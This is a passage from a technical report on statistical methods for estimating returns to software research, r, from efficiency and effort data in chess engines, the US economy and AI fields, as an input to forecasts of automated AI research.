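Ho writes that moving from 3x to 10x software progress per year should raise estimates of r "several-fold". With this method it only doubles them, because r compares growth rates, not yearly multiples.

The ratio equals λ/β only in steady growth. When the growth rate of efficiency is itself changing, the Jones law gives

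d(ln g_A)/dt = λ · g_I − β · g_A

where g_A is that growth rate. If g_A is rising, the ratio is below the true r, and if g_A is falling, the ratio is above it. For example, let λ and β both be 0.5, so that r is one, and let effort triple each year. If g_A is rising by 10 per cent a year, the ratio comes out at 0.83 (own arithmetic). On the chess data, the ratio is nearly three times the estimate that Erdil and colleagues got by fitting the full model.

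Cunningham and colleagues use the 1.0 in the table for their rough calibration and argue that past progress was smooth enough to justify it. But their progress figure covers 2012 to 2023, while the staff counts start in 2022. If progress has since risen towards 10x, as Ho believes, growth hasn't been steady, and neither 1.0 nor 2.1 is a safe estimate.

### Checks before accepting a pair of series

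- Cut both series to the same years. This matters most for recent data. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that runs AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort growth from 2023 is a poor match for progress in 2026.
- List the main improvements behind the rise in A and ask who made them. A 10x figure that includes post-training needs an effort series that includes the people and firms supplying post-training data.
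- Recalculate A against a recent baseline and at a second scale of training. If most of the growth disappears, the original series was largely recording bigger training runs.
- Split the period in half and compare growth rates. A large change in the growth of A means that the ratio isn't measuring λ/β.
- With enough data, test whether the effort series predicts progress better than a model with λ = 0, in which effort has no influence. Erdil and colleagues call this a basic threshold, and report that often no available measure of effort passes it.
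- Replace each series with its closest defensible rival and calculate r again. If the answer crosses one, as it does between staff growth of 2x and 3x, publish both values.

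## Estimating r from the data available

Once an analyst has series for efficiency and effort, the choice of method depends mostly on the number of efficiency readings. The Jones law has three unknowns (θ, β and λ), so solving for all of them takes growth rates over at least three periods, which means four readings of A. Random noise adds at least one more unknown. Plenty of readings are available for chess engines and the US economy, but for most areas of AI there is only an average growth rate over several years.

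Erdil and colleagues compare four methods: dividing one growth rate by the other, linear regression, maximum likelihood and Bayesian updating. Regression needs more data than division, and maximum likelihood works best with even more. Bayesian updating can start from a single observation because the analyst's prior assumptions make up for the missing data.

### Dividing the growth rates

The growth-ratio method estimates r by dividing the average growth rate of efficiency by the average growth rate of effort. It doesn't estimate λ or β separately, or give a margin of error. For the US economy between 1948 and 2014, dividing 1.41 by 5.15 gives an r of 0.27. Erdil and colleagues consider the method suitable for rough calculations and order-of-magnitude estimates.

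Steady growth guarantees that the ratio equals λ/β, but the ratio can come close without it. To see when, solve the Jones law for the change in efficiency between two dates:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = β · θ · ∫ I^λ dt

The integral adds up effort from t₁ to t₂, raised at each moment to the power λ. Suppose effort rises throughout. If λ is large, the most recent effort outweighs all earlier effort, so efficiency follows current effort closely and the ratio is accurate. If λ is small, early effort counts for nearly as much as later effort, and efficiency can rise a good deal even when effort hardly grows, so the ratio may be badly wrong.

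An analyst who already knows λ can solve for β from three readings of A and the effort between them. Bloom and colleagues, who assumed λ = 1, used an approximate version of this method. They compared research productivity in an early period and a late one, and measured how much efficiency rose in between. Erdil and colleagues estimate that this approximation changes β by a few per cent for the US economy. They still advise against it because the error can be larger elsewhere and the exact equation avoids it.

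### Fitting a straight line to logarithms

Taking logarithms turns the Jones law into a straight-line relationship:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β · log A + λ · log I

The analyst divides the record into short periods and notes how fast efficiency grew in each, how high it was at the start and how much effort went in. Ordinary linear regression then gives separate estimates of β and λ, each with a standard error. The method is easy to carry out correctly, so it also provides a benchmark for more elaborate models.

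The regression breaks down if efficiency ever stands still or falls, because zero and negative growth rates have no usable logarithm. US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues couldn't use regression on the US data. Measuring growth over longer periods would smooth over such falls, but the approximation needs effort to stay roughly constant within each period, which requires short periods.

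A more common problem is that efficiency and effort rise together. If both have grown exponentially, the data can't separate β from λ, since doubling both exponents (and adjusting θ) would fit just as well. The correlation between the two US series is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this reduces 67 yearly readings to the equivalent of about three for separating the exponents. The ratio λ/β can be estimated much better, because the data still show how fast one series grew relative to the other.

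### Adding random shocks

Real efficiency series fluctuate, so an analyst can add a random term to the Jones law and calculate how probable the observed series would be under each combination of parameter values. Maximum likelihood picks the combination under which the observed series is most probable. With plenty of data and a good model of the randomness, this is the most accurate of the four methods, and it works even when efficiency falls in some years.

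The analyst has to decide how to model the randomness in research. In the models of Erdil and colleagues, effort works like the speed of a clock. When the clock runs twice as fast, average progress per month doubles, but with ordinary bell-curve noise the typical random swing grows by only 41 per cent, because good and bad luck partly cancel. The analyst must also decide whether researchers working at the same moment have separate luck or share it. Erdil and colleagues found that this choice substantially changes their estimates of β, λ and r. An analyst who has little idea which description is right may be safer using regression.

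On the US data, maximum likelihood gave a β of 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51, a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and an r of 0.245. The bootstrap standard error of r was 17.4, and in theory it is infinite, because r is one uncertain number divided by another. The large standard error came from the six in a hundred simulated histories in which λ was negative, which would mean that more research slowed progress. Without them, r was 0.251 with a standard error of 0.056.

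That small standard error depends on assuming that the measured research effort affects US productivity. Erdil and colleagues tested this by comparing the model with a version in which λ is zero. The p-value, the probability of seeing at least this large an improvement in fit if effort had no effect, was 0.13, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Anyone relying on the precision of the US estimate therefore needs other grounds for believing that the effect exists.

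### The Stockfish chess engine

The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, record how much each new version gains on the Elo scale, the chess rating system. They have also measured how much the rating rises when the program gets more computing time. Erdil and colleagues used that relationship to convert rating gains into efficiency gains, with about 99 points equal to a doubling of efficiency (calculated here from their formula). This gave them 255 efficiency readings, starting in 2013.

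They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the distributed platform where the project tries out proposed changes. These counts are an unusually detailed record of research, although they measure experiments and not the people who think of them.

Efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. A jump that large is practically impossible under normally distributed noise, and a model restricted to such noise can give biased exponents. Erdil and colleagues therefore chose a family of random processes that allows sudden upward jumps. Even so, jumps like the 2020 one are uncommon in simulations of the fitted model.

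The best fit gives β = 0.476 (standard error 0.066), λ = 0.392 (0.079) and r = 0.825 (0.15). At these values, doubling the number of tests raises the rate of progress by 31 per cent, and each doubling of efficiency lowers the rate of progress from a given number of tests by 28 per cent (own arithmetic). The standard errors are much smaller than in the US case because the number of tests didn't rise in step with efficiency, which made it possible to estimate the two effects separately.

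The chess data also pass the test that the US data failed, with a p-value of 0.004 for an effect of testing on progress. Erdil and colleagues also fitted two models to the first 80 per cent of the record, one with an effect of testing and one without, and used each to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the model with an effect (calculated here from their score of 2.79 natural-log units).

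I'd treat the factor of 16 as mild support. Erdil and colleagues call the advantage slight, and they chose the 80 per cent cut-off so that the 2020 jump would fall in the data used for fitting. With an earlier cut-off, the comparison depended mostly on which model happened to leave more room for large jumps.

### Why dividing the growth rates gives 2.4

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so the growth-ratio estimate is 2.4. That is more than ten standard errors above the fitted value. An analyst with only the two growth rates would have estimated r for chess to be far above the threshold of one.

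The discrepancy arises because efficiency wasn't growing at a steady rate. With the fitted exponents, a 23 per cent annual rise in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only 19 per cent a year. If efficiency nevertheless grew by an average of 55 per cent a year over a decade, the fitted law implies, ignoring random shocks, that growth slowed from about 160 per cent a year at the start to about 30 per cent at the end. Had the number of daily tests stayed flat throughout, efficiency would still have grown by an average of 46 per cent a year (own arithmetic, all rates continuously compounded).

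In the fitted model, the growth in testing accounts for only about 9 of the 55 percentage points. The rest comes from continuing to test at the original rate while many easy improvements remained. Dividing 55 by 23 attributes all of the progress to the growth in testing.

This early advantage lasts longer when λ is small. Near the steady rate, excess growth fades at a yearly rate equal to λ times the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish this product is 9 per cent, so the excess takes almost eight years to halve. With a λ of 2 and the same growth in testing, it would halve in 18 months (own arithmetic). The ratio may therefore not have settled even after ten years of data.

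### When progress also drives effort

The chess estimate assumes that testing affects progress and that progress doesn't affect testing. But developers decide how many tests to run, and they may run more when the engine looks ready to improve. A promising new technique could give them many more ideas to try and also make those ideas more likely to work. Testing and progress would then rise together because of the technique, and the estimate of λ would be too high. If developers instead test more when progress stalls, the estimate would be too low.

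Economists call this problem endogeneity. The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects progress only by changing the amount of research. If a company lent Fishtest many computers for reasons unrelated to chess, the loan might serve as one. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but found none that had enough data and rested on clearly better assumptions. They accept that endogeneity could overturn their finding that testing has any effect. A p-value of 0.004 does not address this problem, because it measures only how easily chance could produce the pattern.

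An experiment would be a more direct solution. Ho and Whitfill, in a 2025 post for Epoch AI, suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and measuring how much software progress each group makes. Since the budgets wouldn't depend on how promising the work looked, any difference between the groups could be attributed to them. They admit that such experiments are expensive at the scale that matters most, because testing an idea at the frontier can take as much computing power as training a leading model.

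### Four fields with one growth rate each

Few fields have records like Stockfish's. Erdil and colleagues also studied four fields for which they had only one average rate of efficiency growth each, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. Maximum likelihood can't identify β, λ and θ from this data, because infinitely many combinations would produce the same growth rate. The researchers used Bayesian updating instead.

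The fields are computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that work out whether a logical formula can be made true) and linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints). In reinforcement learning, efficiency means how little experience a program needs to learn a task.

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Years | Median r | 90% interval | Growth ratio |
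|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

These intervals look surprisingly narrow given that each is based on one observation. Before the update, the upper end of the 90 per cent range for r was about 1,400 times the lower end. After the update, the upper end for computer vision is only three times the lower end.

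The range for r narrows because the single observation bears almost directly on r. The prior for each exponent is very broad, with a median of one and 90 per cent of its probability between 0.08 and 12.7. But Erdil and colleagues also need a prior for the initial growth rate of efficiency, and they centre it on λ/β times the growth rate of effort, which treats steady growth as the typical case. In steady growth, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so observing that ratio rules out most values of r. For computer vision, the median estimate of r is 1.44, almost the same as the growth ratio of 1.45.

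One observation constrains the exponents far less than it constrains their ratio. After the update, the 90 per cent interval for β in computer vision still runs from 0.22 to 4.05, and the interval for λ from 0.29 to 6.02. The median λ is above one in all four fields. Ho and Whitfill call such exponents unrealistic and attribute them to the lack of data, though they hope the ratio is still usable.

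The estimate of r depends a good deal on the prior for the starting growth rate. Erdil and colleagues note that, with their prior, unusually slow progress tends to count partly as evidence of diminishing returns, which lowers the estimate. This may explain why the median for linear programming is 1.08 when the growth ratio is 1.51. They also recommend vague priors in general, because an analyst who lets the data shape the prior counts the same evidence twice.

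No method can check the model's fit in these fields, because the model has four unknowns, counting the size of the random shocks, and can always reproduce the single observation available. With Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues could check whether testing improved the predictions and whether the model held up on later data, but they can do neither here. The prior also allows only positive values of λ, so even if the number of researchers had no influence on progress in one of these fields, the calculation would still produce an estimate of r and an interval for it.

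The quality of the inputs also varies. SAT solvers are the only field whose whole interval lies above one, but their efficiency data are among the weakest. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a study which concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. That conclusion gives only a minimum, so the true rate could be higher. The high r also depends on slow growth in the number of authors, under 9 per cent a year (own calculation from the growth ratio). If SAT solvers benefited from research that their authors published under other headings, that figure is a poor measure of growth in the effort behind them.

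Erdil and colleagues still prefer Bayesian updating to simple division when data are this scarce. Both methods depend on the same untested law, and Bayesian updating at least gives a range. But that range leaves out any uncertainty about whether the law, the prior and the measure of effort are suitable.

### Estimates for today's AI

Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than the four others because the chess data are best. Eth and Davidson prefer the computer vision estimate because computer vision is closer to current AI. Their preference is reasonable, since a training method for image recognition has more in common with a training method for language models than a chess engine does. However, nobody can check the fit of the estimate they start from.

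That number describes the efficiency of training, whereas the simple feedback loop depends on how efficiently AI researchers run. Eth and Davidson argue that the two tend to improve together. They cite OpenAI measurements of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to run a system halved every 15 months and the computing power needed to train one halved every 16 months. They therefore treat an r above one for training as a rough sign that r is above one for running too.

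They then adjust the computer vision figure of 1.4, with its range of 0.8 to 2.4, in three steps:

- They raise it by up to a factor of two because software improvements can stack on top of one another.
- They raise it by another factor of two, which they consider plausible, because efficiency data leave out gains in capability. The change from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT made the system much more useful, for example, but a measure of computing power per result would hardly register it. Together, these two steps bring their range to about 1 to 4.
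- They lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 because computing power for experiments grew during the years behind the estimate, while their scenario holds it fixed.

Their view that r is currently above one refers to the range before the last step. The final range, 0.5 to 2, is centred on one when measured in doublings. Each adjustment is a judgement that changes the estimate by about a factor of two, which is more than the distance from the original estimate's median to either end of its interval. The result therefore depends more on those judgements than on the image-recognition data.

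The adjustment for capability is especially hard to check. Eth and Davidson count a gain in capability as a doubling of software if it adds as much useful thinking as a doubling of efficiency would. This definition is sensible, but applying it requires knowing how many ordinary AI researchers one better researcher is worth, and Ho and Whitfill point out that there is very little data on that. They add that measuring progress in intelligence could even lower the estimate of r, since intelligence has plausibly risen much more slowly than efficiency.

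Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models directly, using two measures of effort. The first was the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing, on the grounds that more productive researchers publish more. They applied the same Bayesian method as before to these counts. The median r was above one in all three fields. It was highest for language models, where they report that the whole 90 per cent interval is above one. The three intervals overlap a great deal, so the ranking of the fields means little.

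Their second measure combines OpenAI's computing power and staff between 2022 and 2025. It assumes that software progress has been steady, which lets them divide growth rates:

r = g_A / (ε · g_K + (1 − ε) · g_L)

Here g_K and g_L are the growth rates of computing power and staff, and ε is computing power's share of research spending, which they put at about 0.67. With g_A at 1.1, g_K at 1.3 and g_L at 0.85, all compounded continuously, r is about 0.96 (own calculation). This figure does not include their later correction for scarce computing power.

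So for the same field, counting papers puts r above one and counting OpenAI's resources puts it just below, probably because OpenAI has grown faster than the research literature. Both measures are incomplete. Papers on language processing leave out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections (shortcuts between the layers of a neural network), which language models took from computer vision. OpenAI's resources leave out the academic research that the company draws on. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly, in which case including it would raise r.

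The spending share hardly affects the second estimate. Ho and Whitfill consider values of ε from 0.59 to 0.75, which give values of r from 0.99 down to 0.93. The rate of software progress matters far more. If we used Ho's tenfold yearly gain instead of the threefold gain assumed here, r would be 2.0 (own arithmetic).

All of these language-model estimates start from average rates of progress, so they don't test whether the measured effort had any effect on language models. An analyst with a long, dated series of efficiency measurements could run that test, as Erdil and colleagues did for Stockfish.

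## Interpreting an interval that contains one

The 95 per cent interval for r runs from 0.53 to 1.12 for the Stockfish chess engine, and the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision. Both contain one, so neither is enough to tell whether progress would speed up or slow down once AI systems did the research. But an interval that contains one does not imply that r must be about one, that the odds of acceleration are even, or that the data are useless.

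An interval contains the values of r that the data can't exclude at a chosen confidence level, and an r of one has no special status among them. If the errors in the chess estimate of 0.825 follow a bell curve, the data fit an r of 0.65 exactly as well as an r of one, and they fit 0.825 about twice as well as either. Whether the interval contains one also depends on the confidence level, and a 75 per cent interval from the same data ends just below one (own arithmetic).

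When an interval contains one, returns are also not necessarily as likely to be above one as below it. Most of the chess interval lies below one, while most of the computer vision interval lies above it.

Although the chess interval contains one, it excludes both the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy and the median of 1.44 for computer vision. With β at its fitted value of 0.476, the two ends of the interval imply that the growth rate after ten doublings of efficiency would be between 0.2 and 1.5 times its starting value (own arithmetic). An analyst can therefore reject a chess forecast in which the growth rate doubles over that stretch, even without knowing whether r is above or below one.

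### Failing to reject one

A significance test of r = 1 assumes that r is one and calculates how often chance would produce an estimate at least as far from one as the actual estimate. For chess, that probability is about 24 per cent (own arithmetic), well above the usual 5 per cent cut-off. Erdil and colleagues accordingly report that their chess estimate is significantly greater than zero but not significantly less than one.

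An interval for r can contain one because r is close to one or because the data are too noisy to tell. Noisier data make it easier to fail to reject one, and with noisy enough data an analyst would also fail to reject 0.1 and 10. Failing to reject one is therefore not evidence that r is one.

An analyst who wants to show that r is close to one needs an equivalence test, which presumes that r differs meaningfully from one until the data show otherwise. The analyst chooses a band of values close enough to one for the difference not to matter, say 0.9 to 1.1, then tests two claims, that r is 0.9 or less and that r is 1.1 or more. The analyst concludes that r is practically one only after rejecting both. With a 5 per cent cut-off for each test, this is the same as checking that the whole 90 per cent interval lies inside the band.

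For chess, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.58 to 1.07, so the data reject an r of 1.1 or more. The equivalence test fails because the lower end of the interval is far below the band, so the data don't support the claim that r is about one.

Even with an estimate of exactly one, passing the test would have required a standard error of about 0.06 instead of 0.15. That would take about six times the original amount of data if precision improves with the square root of the sample size. A four-in-five chance of passing when r really is one would take about 19 times the original amount (own arithmetic).

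The analyst should choose the band before seeing the estimate, based on its consequences for the growth rate. Over ten doublings, an r of 1.1 raises the growth rate by 41 per cent if β is 0.5 and doubles it if β is 1 (own arithmetic). A band for λ − β, such as −0.05 to 0.05, would have the same consequences whatever the value of β, because λ − β alone determines how much each doubling changes the growth rate.

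### Why a ratio is awkward

Because r is λ divided by β, equal errors in β produce very unequal errors in r. Suppose λ is known to be 0.4 and β is 0.5, give or take 0.3. Then r is 0.8 at the central value, 0.5 if β is 0.8, and 2 if β is 0.2. If β could be close to zero, r could be very large, and it could also be negative if β could fall slightly below zero.

In the US productivity data, research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, which leaves only about three useful readings out of 67 for separating the exponents. The useful number is the actual number times 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation. The standard error of each exponent is therefore more than four times as large as it would be if the series were uncorrelated. The rough 95 per cent intervals run from 0.5 to 10.3 for β and from −0.3 to 2.9 for λ (own arithmetic).

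The bootstrap standard error of 17.4 for r means little, because the theoretical standard error is infinite and another hundred simulated histories could give a very different figure. A single history with an r of about 175 would be enough to produce 17.4 if the other 99 were close to the estimate (own arithmetic).

Discarding the six simulated histories with a negative λ lowers the standard error to 0.056, but those six are evidence that measured research effort may not matter at all. Erdil and colleagues treat six in a hundred as a p-value of about 0.06 for the claim that λ is positive, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

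Erdil and colleagues conclude that a reader who doubts the link between measured research and US productivity may reasonably reject both the estimate of 0.32 for r and the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They think their result strengthens earlier criticism by Alexey Guzey and others, who argued that the findings of Bloom and colleagues depend on how Bloom and colleagues measured research.

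### Testing without dividing

Fieller's method, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, gives a confidence set for a ratio without treating the ratio itself as bell-shaped. To check a candidate value r₀, the analyst calculates λ − r₀ · β, which would be zero if r₀ were right and both exponents were known exactly. The candidate stays in the 95 per cent set if the result is within 1.96 standard errors of zero:

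(λ − r₀ · β)² ≤ 1.96² · (s_λ² − 2 · r₀ · cov + r₀² · s_β²)

Here s_λ and s_β are the standard errors of the two exponents, and cov is their covariance, which measures how much their errors tend to go in the same direction.

According to *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007), the confidence set for a ratio is a lopsided interval in benign cases, but in bad ones it is either two separate pieces that stretch to infinity or the whole number line. *Ratios* (2007), a guide, explains that the set is a bounded interval only if the denominator's confidence interval does not contain zero.

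An interval that stretches to infinity is the correct answer when β might be zero. Both works cite a theorem that any method that always returns a finite interval for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, is always finite, so one labelled "95 per cent" might contain the true value far less often than that.

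For chess the recipe introduces little error, because β is seven standard errors above zero. Erdil and colleagues plot the bootstrap values of λ and β but don't report their covariance. The published standard error of r implies a correlation of roughly 0.48 between the errors of the two exponents, and with that correlation Fieller's method gives an interval from 0.54 to 1.15, close to the simple interval of 0.53 to 1.12 (own arithmetic).

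For the US economy, β is only 2.2 standard errors above zero. If the errors in the two exponents are about as correlated as the two series, Fieller's 95 per cent interval for r runs from about −0.5 to 0.3. The simple recipe with a standard error of 0.056 gives 0.14 to 0.36, which leaves out the possibility that research effort has no effect. At the 99 per cent level the interval for β contains zero, so Fieller's set is unbounded (own arithmetic).

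Someone who only needs to know whether r is above or below one can test whether λ − β is zero instead of computing the full confidence set. This is Fieller's method with r₀ = 1. The test also gives the right answer when β is negative and λ is positive. In that case r is negative, and therefore below one, but growth under automated research still speeds up because λ − β is positive.

In chess, λ − β is −0.084 with a standard error of about 0.075, so its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.23 to 0.06. The one-sided p-value is about 0.13, but ignoring the correlation between the two exponents would raise it to 0.21 (my calculation). A paper that reports λ and β should therefore also report their covariance or the standard error of the difference.

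The same test makes the US result look less decisive. With a standard error of 0.056, r is 13 standard errors below one. But λ − β is only about 2.4 standard errors below zero, enough to reject r = 1 at the 95 per cent level but not at the 99 per cent level (own arithmetic). The two results differ because the data are consistent with both exponents being small. If both are small, λ can still be a quarter of β even though λ − β is close to zero.

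### The probability that r exceeds one

If r for chess were exactly one, an estimate of 0.825 or lower would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time. This one-sided p-value is also the probability that r exceeds one, but only if the errors are normally distributed and every value of r was considered equally likely before seeing the data (a flat prior).

The probability that r exceeds one depends on the prior. It falls to about 9 per cent with the vague prior that Erdil and colleagues used for r in their four Bayesian fields, because that prior gives less weight to higher values of r. An analyst who expected r to be about 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.4, would end up at about 23 per cent (own arithmetic). The chess data lead all three analysts to consider an r below one more likely, but are too weak to make them agree on the probability.

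More data would narrow the interval, but slowly. If the estimate stayed at 0.825, excluding one from the 95 per cent interval would require about 2.8 times as much data. The records so far cover roughly ten years, so this would take another 18 years of Stockfish development at the same pace. But the estimate would also change as data came in, so even if the true r is 0.825, an analyst with 2.8 times the data would have only an even chance of excluding one, and would need almost six times the data for a four-in-five chance (own arithmetic). Over several decades, λ and β might also change.

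For the four fields with Bayesian estimates, the published percentiles of the posterior distribution give bounds on the probability that r is below one. In computer vision, for example, the 5th percentile is 0.82 and the 25th is 1.24, so this probability is between 5 and 25 per cent. The last column gives this report's own estimate of the probability for each field, interpolated between the percentiles.

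| Field | Percentiles nearest to one | Probability that r exceeds one | Rough value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 5th: 0.82, 25th: 1.24 | 75–95% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5th: 0.46, 25th: 1.10 | 75–95% | 78% |
| SAT solvers | 5th: 1.28 | above 95% | not available |
| Linear programming | 25th: 0.68, 50th: 1.08 | 50–75% | 54% |

These probabilities have to be compared with the prior probabilities. Erdil and colleagues gave λ and β the same prior, so their ratio had a 50 per cent prior probability of being above one. For linear programming, the data raised this to about 54 per cent, which is hardly any evidence that the ratio is above one. A reader who saw only that the median was above one might think the evidence was stronger.

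Because the prior odds were even, the final odds measure the strength of the evidence. For computer vision, they are between 3 to 1 and 19 to 1 in favour of r being above one. A sceptic who started with a 20 per cent chance that r exceeds one, but kept the shape of the original prior on each side of one, should move to between 43 and 83 per cent (own arithmetic).

Epoch AI's post describes all four results as not statistically significant. This seems inconsistent with the result for SAT solvers, whose whole 90 per cent interval lies above one. The post may be using a stricter standard, since extrapolating from the published percentiles puts the lower end of a 95 per cent interval at almost exactly one (own arithmetic). Whichever standard it uses, the label groups linear programming, where returns are about equally likely to be above or below one, with SAT solvers, where the posterior probability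 that they are above one exceeds 95 per cent.

Later estimates have not removed the ambiguity. Ho and Whitfill warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Their 90 per cent intervals for r, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists in a note, are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The computer vision interval implies a probability of about 76 per cent that r exceeds one (own arithmetic), compared with about 88 per cent from the earlier estimate for that field.

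Tadepalli simulated 200,000 combinations of efficiency growth and research growth. His r for the efficiency of running AI systems has a median of 1.07 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and it exceeds one in 56 per cent of the draws. He cautions against reading such shares as probabilities, because he chose the ranges for the draws to span the published evidence. Different ranges would give a different share, even with no new facts about AI.

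### Errors that no interval contains

The chess standard error of 0.15 assumes that the Jones law holds with constant exponents, that completed tests measure research effort, and that the chosen random process describes the luck involved in research. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the true r can lie far outside the interval, and more data of the same kind will only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

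Research effort is easy to mismeasure. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college. Erdil and colleagues note that a graduate in 1949 was very different from a graduate in 2015. If analysts count patents instead, a change in patent law can change the count without any change in research. Measured effort then changes while progress doesn't, which makes the estimate of λ too low.

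Measures of progress can be just as unreliable. Erdil and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese productivity grew by 3.6 per cent a year between 1978 and 2004. Another estimate, which starts from a higher figure for China's output in 1978, puts growth near zero. With the same research series, the first estimate gives a positive r and the second gives an r of about zero. A confidence interval calculated from either productivity series would not account for the other.

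Counting gains that depended on larger training runs makes the estimates of r for AI too high, and leaving out post-training could make them too low. Nobody knows the size of either error well enough to assume that they cancel.

The model itself may fail when growth is very fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that researchers have checked growth models of this type against growth rates of a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion could involve rates of ten per cent or far more. Some research steps must happen in sequence, and hardware can run only so fast, so a model that fits slow growth may overstate what a huge automated workforce could do.

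The 12 per cent probability that r exceeds one is for chess engines. To apply the chess estimate to AI research, an analyst has to allow for how much r differs between fields. The central estimates for software range from 0.83 for chess to 3.54 for SAT solvers. If r in AI research typically differs from r in chess by 0.3 in either direction, the 95 per cent interval widens to between 0.17 and 1.48, and the probability that r exceeds one rises from 12 to 30 per cent (own arithmetic with an assumed difference).

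An analyst can show this uncertainty by weighting each comparison. If chess and computer vision get equal weight as guides to AI research, the probability that r exceeds one is the average of 12 and 88 per cent, or 50 per cent. Someone who gives chess three times as much weight, in line with Epoch AI's preference for the best data, gets 31 per cent. Someone with the opposite weights, closer to the view of Eth and Davidson, gets 69 per cent (own arithmetic with invented weights). Even odds can be a reasonable conclusion, but here they come from disagreement about which field resembles AI research, not from both intervals containing one.

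### Why pooling doesn't remove shared errors

Combining several fields might help settle whether r exceeds one, since independent errors tend to cancel. The median is above one in all four fields with Bayesian estimates, which would happen one time in 16 if each median were equally likely to fall on either side. Multiplying the odds from the four fields, using the lowest value in each bracket, gives odds of at least 171 to 1 that r exceeds one (own arithmetic).

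That calculation is wrong for two reasons. Each field has its own r, so evidence about SAT solvers is not direct evidence about computer vision. The four estimates also share their main assumptions. Erdil and colleagues measured effort in all four fields by counting authors in the same database, and used the same law of motion and the same form of prior. If true research effort grew 1.5 times as fast as the number of authors in every field, perhaps because researchers also gained computing power, all four estimates would be too high. Dividing the medians by 1.5 lowers computer vision to 0.96 and linear programming to 0.72 (own arithmetic).

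The standard error of an average of n fields shows how little pooling can do about this:

standard error = √(shared² + own²/n)

Here "own" is the typical error specific to one field and "shared" is the typical error common to all of them. If both are 0.3 and there are four fields, the standard error of the average is 0.34. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.21. Adding more fields would never bring the true standard error below 0.3 (my calculation).

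Pooling estimates can hide disagreement between them. Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast efficiency grows each year, continuously compounded (1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09). The lowest covers only the part of the progress measured by Gundlach and colleagues that doesn't depend on the scale of training. His pooled estimate is 0.92, with a range from 0.42 to 2.02, so the lowest estimate falls far outside the range. The range is narrow because he averages the uncertainty within each source and doesn't add the differences between sources.

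One can instead draw from each source in proportion to its weight. The share of draws with r above one hardly changes, at about 57 per cent, but the lower end of the 95 per cent interval falls from 0.45 to below 0.1 (own arithmetic). The new lower end reflects a separate scenario in which very little of the measured software progress would continue without larger training runs.

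## Correcting the estimate for automated research

Estimates of r come from years in which companies hired more researchers and bought more chips. But the threshold of one applies when AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips. To compare an estimate with that threshold, an analyst has to correct for the kind of efficiency measured in the data, for experiments that need computing power, and for research tasks that weaker AI systems can't do, however many of them are running.

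### From cheaper training to cheaper researchers

In the simple feedback loop, A must measure how efficiently a trained system runs. The computer vision data that Epoch AI used measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data it used measure sample efficiency, or how much experience a system needs to learn. A company that halves the compute needed to train a model and changes nothing else can still run only as many copies as before.

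Companies can turn savings on training into savings on running a model by training a smaller model for longer. Tadepalli cites a rough estimate that cutting running costs tenfold takes between ten and a hundred times as much training compute. At that rate, the computer vision return of 1.44 for training would translate into a return of between 0.72 and 1.44 for running, not counting improvements that lower running costs directly (own arithmetic).

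Direct evidence on running costs comes mostly from prices. Eth and Davidson cite an informal analysis in which the amount of text processed per dollar, at a fixed level of language model quality, doubled about every 3.6 months, while the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months. Since prices also fall when chips get cheaper or profit margins shrink, they chose a value in between and assumed that running and training efficiency both double every six months.

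Tadepalli prefers an estimate that removes the contribution of hardware. It uses the prices of openly available models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and implies that the efficiency of running models grew 3.22-fold a year. Dividing that growth rate by his figure for the growth of research staff gives an r of 1.36, compared with 1.15 when the numerator is the growth of pre-training efficiency (own arithmetic).

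The correction therefore raises r by about a fifth, but the measurement is poor. The 90 per cent interval for the yearly gain runs from 1.54-fold to 6.75-fold, which alone puts r anywhere between 0.5 and 2.2 (own arithmetic). The measurement also rests on a small set of models from April 2024 to November 2025. For sample efficiency, there isn't even a rough conversion, because a system that learns from less experience may well be a better researcher but doesn't cost less to run.

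### Labour, computing power and the elasticity of substitution

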